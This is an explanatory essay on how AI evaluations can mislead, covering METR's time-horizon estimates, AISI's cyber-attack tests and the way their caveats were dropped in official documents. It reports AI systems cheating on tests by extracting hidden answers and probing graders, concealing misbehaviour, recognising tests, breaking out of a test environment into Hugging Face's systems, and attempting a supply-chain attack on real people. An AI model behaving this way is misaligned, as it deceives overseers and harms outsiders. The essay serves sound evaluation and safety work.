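The choice of tasks affects shorter horizons too. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Some of this was random variation. The estimated doubling time for horizons since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

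METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well, so its failure is a bigger problem for interpreting the older part of the trend than for comparing recent systems.

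Forecasts that extrapolate the trend can be too low as well as too high. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

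METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Three horizons from the same runs

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system often got round the tasks instead of solving them, a problem that adding longer tasks would not have solved. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and detected more of it than in any other public system it had tested with the same basic setup.

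The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first method is right for measuring whether the system did the task as instructed, but it may understate what the system could do, because the system might have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting the attempts as successes may overstate what the system could do, because finding a hidden answer is no evidence that it can do work for which no answer exists yet. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than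 five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the system would not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and a long-term trend that suggested nothing exceptional. The conclusion may well have been right, but it depended mostly on evidence from outside the time horizon test.

The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR words its instructions. A company with different instructions could see more or less cheating, so even a test scored without errors would leave some doubt about what the system will do there.

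### Beginners in a laboratory

AI systems have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. These results raised the concern that AI could help beginners do dangerous biological work. Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helped beginners in a real laboratory, in what they describe as the largest public randomised trial on the subject.

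Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI systems or only the internet. They preregistered the design, fixed their statistical plan before learning who had been in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

These percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to measure the effect precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. Fewer than 7% succeeded without AI, so the results are consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate. But the low success rate with AI is evidence against the idea that high scores on written tests meant most beginners could now do the work.

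The written tests did not measure manual skill, or whether a beginner would know what to ask or how to use the answer. These omissions matter little for measuring knowledge, but a great deal for predicting success in the laboratory. The trial used AI systems from mid-2025. No comparable trial of the stronger systems released in 2026 seems to have appeared, so the result is weak evidence about how much those systems could help a beginner.

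### AI systems doing AI research

Kirgis and colleagues compared how well AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a long series of actions such as writing and running programs, perform on tests and in research. They gave agents the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers knew the problems well, and they graded the results.

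The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could answer 30% of such questions would still fail both questions in a random pair 49% of the time (0.7²). The authors may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. But this kind of test covers choosing what to try and interpreting the results, which METR's automatically marked tasks largely leave out.

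METR has found a similar gap in its own work, where agents performed substantially worse when researchers judged the overall quality of their work than when it was marked automatically. For its November 2026 update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

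### Success on a company's own tasks

Companies can compare benchmark scores with the work their staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, using the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, 11.3 hours, was about five times the October figure. That ratio is very uncertain because the estimate's confidence interval extended down to 5 hours, but real tasks were clearly harder for the agents than test tasks of the same nominal length.

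The growth rate carried over better. The horizon rose from 50 minutes to a little over 2 hours in seven months, which means it doubled about every five months. That is close to the four-month doubling time that METR and others have found for recent benchmark results. The calculation is rough because it uses two points for each month, and both horizons lie at or below the short end of the data.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical of the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict, and that the gap is widening. Both findings can be true, because a system may start to succeed on more long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The 80% figure is more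 useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, though it still allows one failure in five.

OpenAI's figures rely on its own estimates of the success rates and of how long the tasks would take a human, which outsiders can't check. Its researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents. If they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the agents' progress, but if they learned which tasks to avoid, the figures overstate it.

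An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI systems. The 79% figure would be more useful than any overall horizon to a manager deciding whether to leave a training run to an agent overnight.

### From benchmarks to the speed of AI development

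Some predictions are about the pace of AI development as a whole. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmarks showed an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

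Evidence from outside the benchmarks did little to settle this. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest system let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had replied with little thought and because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore can't see most of the grounds for the estimate.

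### When an AI system recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a system handles a test task as it would handle the same task in real use. *Evaluation awareness* means that a system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. For example, it might follow its instructions more carefully when a situation looks artificial than when it looks real.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported how often a system's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also found evidence that recognising a test made systems less likely to act covertly, for instance by withholding information from the user.

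A made-up example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 9.8%, which is almost correct. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 8.1%, still a fair guide. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1.9% and badly underestimate the problem.

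The rise to 20.6% would therefore not have ruined the tests by itself. But Apollo Research and OpenAI could count a test as recognised only if the system said so, and it may have recognised more than it mentioned. Some mentions may also have made no difference to what it did, so the rate does not directly measure how far the results were wrong.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol do a substantial amount of reasoning about the evaluation environment, though it did not publish a rate or estimate the effect on its results. The system cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour. Because this was fairly obvious and OpenAI had found and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably detect worse misbehaviour. METR might be more worried if a future system misbehaved much less in tests, because that system could have learned to avoid detection.

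A trustworthy system and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get the same score, just as two drag laws can fit the same measurements. Running more tests that the system recognises would not distinguish the two. METR considers it impossible to determine which kind a system is with a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

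## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluation, and which do not

An AI system might behave better while someone is testing it, a problem bridge designers never had. But most of the habits that would have helped in the engineering cases, such as recording what a test covered and repeating it after a change, are useful for AI systems too. An evaluation from April 2026 is a good example, because the evaluators stated its limits plainly and many other people then wrote about it.

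The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break into computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

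It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts. Three attempts reached 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### State the tested range

AISI listed several ways in which its network was an easier target than many real ones:

- Nobody was defending the network, and it had no defensive software.
- The AI system paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.
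- AISI had already given the system access to the network.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the system could attack well-defended ones. This is close to the reporting that NASA's standard calls for from engineers, because it gives readers both the result and the limits of the evidence.

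Many evaluators leave out information readers need to interpret their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that developers may describe a score as above the human average without explaining which humans they mean. Some report only results from systems with their safeguards switched on, which may make a system look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

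A stated condition can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The evaluators had told the systems that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the systems to the internet.

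Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its systems' activity. It later found a fourth in records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. In all four incidents, the evaluators had stated the condition that turned out to be false, so evaluators need to check a test's conditions as well as state them.

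### Do not treat past conservatism as present safety

Columbia's engineers discounted Crater's alarming prediction because the equation had overstated damage in earlier tests. Someone could discount AISI's result in a similar way, because an AI attacker probably looks more dangerous on a network without defenders than it would be on a well-defended one.

But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the test may understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. The two errors have opposite effects and nobody has measured either, so it would be unsafe to assume that the test overstates what an attacker could do.

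Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument from sceptics that comes closer to breaking this rule. The sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only about seven weeks had passed since the launch. If such a system caused a catastrophe once a year on average, there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in seven weeks.

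*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept safeguards on GPT-5.5 at launch and relaxed some of them only for verified security workers. A launch without notable incidents under those safeguards is weak evidence about how a system would behave without them.

### Recheck evidence from an earlier version

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview instead of assuming that the April result still applied. The newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as before (Crisanto et al.).

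This could easily be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a power plant's control system, are better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no system had done so before, including the earlier version.

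AISI had warned that the earlier failure did not necessarily show that the system was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. Anyone who had treated the failure as a safe limit would soon have been wrong.

Retesting is harder to keep up in AI than in rocketry because new versions come out so quickly. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Ariane project had years to run the old guidance unit on the new trajectory.

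### Treat a failed prediction as news about the model

AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete reliably was doubling about every eight months. Crisanto and colleagues report that AISI has since revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the old rate and about 5.9 at the new one.

AISI was right to update the estimate, but we cannot tell from the new rate alone why the old one failed. The engineers at Nicoll Highway also adjusted their model to fit the latest measurements, and it still contained the mistake that had made the first prediction wrong. A forecaster who changes only the doubling time similarly risks keeping the mistake behind the earlier forecast.

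AISI looked for causes after a more serious surprise in July 2026. While it was testing Claude Mythos 5, a later system, the AI attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other people rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI acknowledged that its evaluation design choices had partly enabled this, but said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. It asked METR for an independent review.

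*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why it had happened. Raising an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave would not have tested any explanation.

### Carry the caveats with the number

Specialist reporters mostly included the limits of the 32-step result in their coverage. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* all gave the success rate and explained that nobody was defending the network. CyberScoop quoted AISI's sentence about well-defended systems. City AM, a more general business newspaper, reduced the limits to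 "weak systems in controlled environments" in *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*.

AISI had not tested Mythos Preview on any hardened networks, but Help Net Security's summary wrongly said AISI had found that the model can't reliably attack them.

Two official letters left out the success rate and all of the limits. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) called the system "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any other that AISI had assessed. Six days later, Black (2026), writing for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, told operators of essential services in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* that AISI had found the system "incrementally more capable".

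Two papers for financial authorities discussed the simulated attack itself. They were Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Crisanto and colleagues wrote a third, also for the BIS. The table shows what happened to the success rate and to the three limits listed earlier:

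| Document | Success rate | Limits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 3 of 10 | All three |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 3 of 10 | All three |
| The Decoder | 3 of 10 | All three |
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | Not given | None |
| Black, 21 April | Not given | None |
| Adrian and colleagues, June | Not given | None |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July | "Some attempts", with the number of attempts in a note to a graph | None |
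| Crisanto and colleagues, September | 6 of 10, for the newer version | All three |

The limits were kept in all three specialist articles but in only one of the five official documents. This is a small sample that follows a single, unusually clear report, but the pattern resembles the uncertainty absorption in the Columbia case. Unlike in that case, anyone could look up the original source, AISI's page, and Black's letter linked to it.

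Leaving out the limits matters more in some documents than in others. Kendall and Jarvis advised companies to fix basic weaknesses such as outdated software and missing backups. That is good advice whether or not Mythos Preview can break into a well-defended network, and AISI gave similar advice. Adrian and colleagues left out the limit their readers most needed, because they were writing about banks, which probably defend their networks much better than AISI's simulated company did.

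A cost estimate can mislead when it leaves out the success rate. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens and would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. But 100 million tokens was AISI's limit for one attempt. If every attempt reached that limit and 3 in 10 succeeded, each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000.

They add that an attack with a cheaper system such as DeepSeek could cost as little as $50 to $100, although they show no results for DeepSeek on this test. Crisanto and colleagues repeat both prices without giving a success rate. Their paper includes the limits of AISI's test, but the cost estimate was already missing its limits when they repeated it.

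### No agreed measure of distance

Investigators could say the foam that struck Columbia was 400 times larger than the largest test piece, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure how much a bank's network differs from AISI's simulated one. They can count steps, computers and tokens, and METR can show when a task is longer than the ones it has tested. But nobody knows how to combine these measurements with the presence of a defender, who might stop every attack or none.

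The figure of 400 showed that the engineers had left the tested range, but not what would happen outside it. AI evaluators often have no number to show even that they have left the tested range.

Engineers could also use physics to help decide which variables to measure, such as the size, speed and density of the foam. They still overlooked some things that mattered, including that foam could bend a carbon panel until it broke. AI evaluators have no established theory from which to draw up a similar list, and some of the important variables may lie outside the AI system. Crisanto and colleagues argue that banks should assess the whole arrangement, including how much time, computing power and access to other systems the AI has.

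Crisanto and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test was given a set of hacking problems to solve. Instead of solving them, it broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where it expected to find the answers. They consider this preliminary evidence that abilities seen in tests carry over to real networks. They add that OpenAI had relaxed its normal safeguards and supplied substantial computing power, so the incident does not directly show what a member of the public could do with a released system.

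Statisticians call a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in real use *distribution shift*, and they can correct for some kinds of it. Suppose an AI system breaks into 60% of networks with outdated software and 20% of those with current software. A test with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 40%. If 90% of real networks have current software and 10% have outdated software, an evaluator can weight the results by those proportions and predict a success rate of 24% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%).

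Giving some test results more weight works only if the test includes some of every important kind of case. AISI's test had no defended networks, so an evaluator has no results on them to weight more heavily. An evaluator could also train a program to tell test cases from real ones. If it succeeds, the two sets differ, but the difference might be harmless, such as how people format their files.

### The tested system can react

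An AI system may act differently if it thinks it is being tested, whereas the force of a foam strike doesn't depend on whether anyone is filming it. An AI system may also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This suggests that its attacks were not all honest mistakes about whether it was in a simulation. The researchers found similar results with AI systems from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the system's reasoning mentions that the test is a simulation.

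Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because the system may have recognised the test. A system that attacks someone in a test after inventing a reason to think the person is simulated could invent the same reason in real use.

### Cheap tests and monitoring in use

AI evaluators can repeat their tests far more easily than the Columbia investigators, who had few spare wing panels. Repetition matters because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 in 100, it would run from about 21% to 40%. At the prices Aldasoro and colleagues give, 100 attempts might cost $500,000 to $1 million, much less than a rocket.

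More attempts on the same undefended network would not show what happens on a defended one, so it would be more useful to run some of them on networks that differ in one respect, such as whether someone is watching for intruders. AISI plans to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. This would extend the tested range, as a taller tower would in the falling-ball example.

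Evaluators can also keep measuring after release. Crisanto and colleagues report OpenAI's view that developers can't anticipate every behaviour through controlled tests, so they should release systems gradually, monitor them closely and be ready to pause or reverse the release. This is a good approach when evaluators can't measure how far real conditions are from test conditions, because it gives them evidence from real use.

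Nicoll Highway had monitoring, but the engineers raised the alarm levels when the walls moved too far. AI developers would need to decide in advance which observations will make them stop. Monitoring also comes too late for a failure that causes harm immediately, as Ariane 501's did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring could become harder if AI systems give invalid justifications for what they do.

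A developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading downloadable systems were about four to seven months behind the best restricted ones. Monitoring a restricted system may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare before others can use similar abilities without safeguards.

### Proposals for declaring the limits

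Developers already publish *system cards*, documents that describe a new AI system and the tests they ran on it. These can contain a lot of evidence, but a reader may struggle to find the important limit. The card for Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to Adrian and colleagues. Reviewers of the Ariane software missed a crucial assumption because there was so much documentation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting template that specifies what evaluators must disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. It aims to let outsiders judge the tests for themselves, which they can't do if a report leaves out the human comparison or the state of the safeguards. As with NASA's standard, a report can include everything required and still describe a poor test.

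A *safety case* goes further. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Before Mythos Preview, for example, a developer might have argued as follows:

1. Our system cannot take over AISI's undefended network.
2. Well-defended networks are harder to take over.
3. Our system therefore cannot take over a well-defended network.

A critic can challenge each line separately, for example by questioning whether ten failed attempts establish the first or whether the second holds for every real network. The first line is false for Mythos Preview, so this argument no longer works. Anthropic restricted access to the system instead, and a new safety case would need evidence that the restriction works.

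Sceptics can object that the science is too immature for AI safety cases, which are borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers have better theories connecting a test to real conditions. An AI developer could write an equally polished argument whose most important step rests only on judgement. The tests may also soon stop being informative. Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos Preview scored 100% on one standard cyber benchmark, and warn that authorities who rely too heavily on scores or developers' assurances could underestimate what AI systems can do.

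Supporters of reporting standards can reasonably reply that immature tests make it more important to declare the limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts that current capability tests have substantial limitations, and treats the failure to report those limitations as part of the problem. Declaring a limit doesn't require a theory of how AI systems generalise. AISI explained what its network lacked in just a few sentences, and specialist reporters understood them.

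This reply is more convincing for templates than for safety cases. An evaluator can truthfully report that a test included no defenders without knowing how much they would have affected the result. But a developer who claims that a system is safe against defended networks needs to know this. A safety case could still be useful by showing that the developer doesn't know, as long as a regulator can accept the evidence and reject the conclusion.
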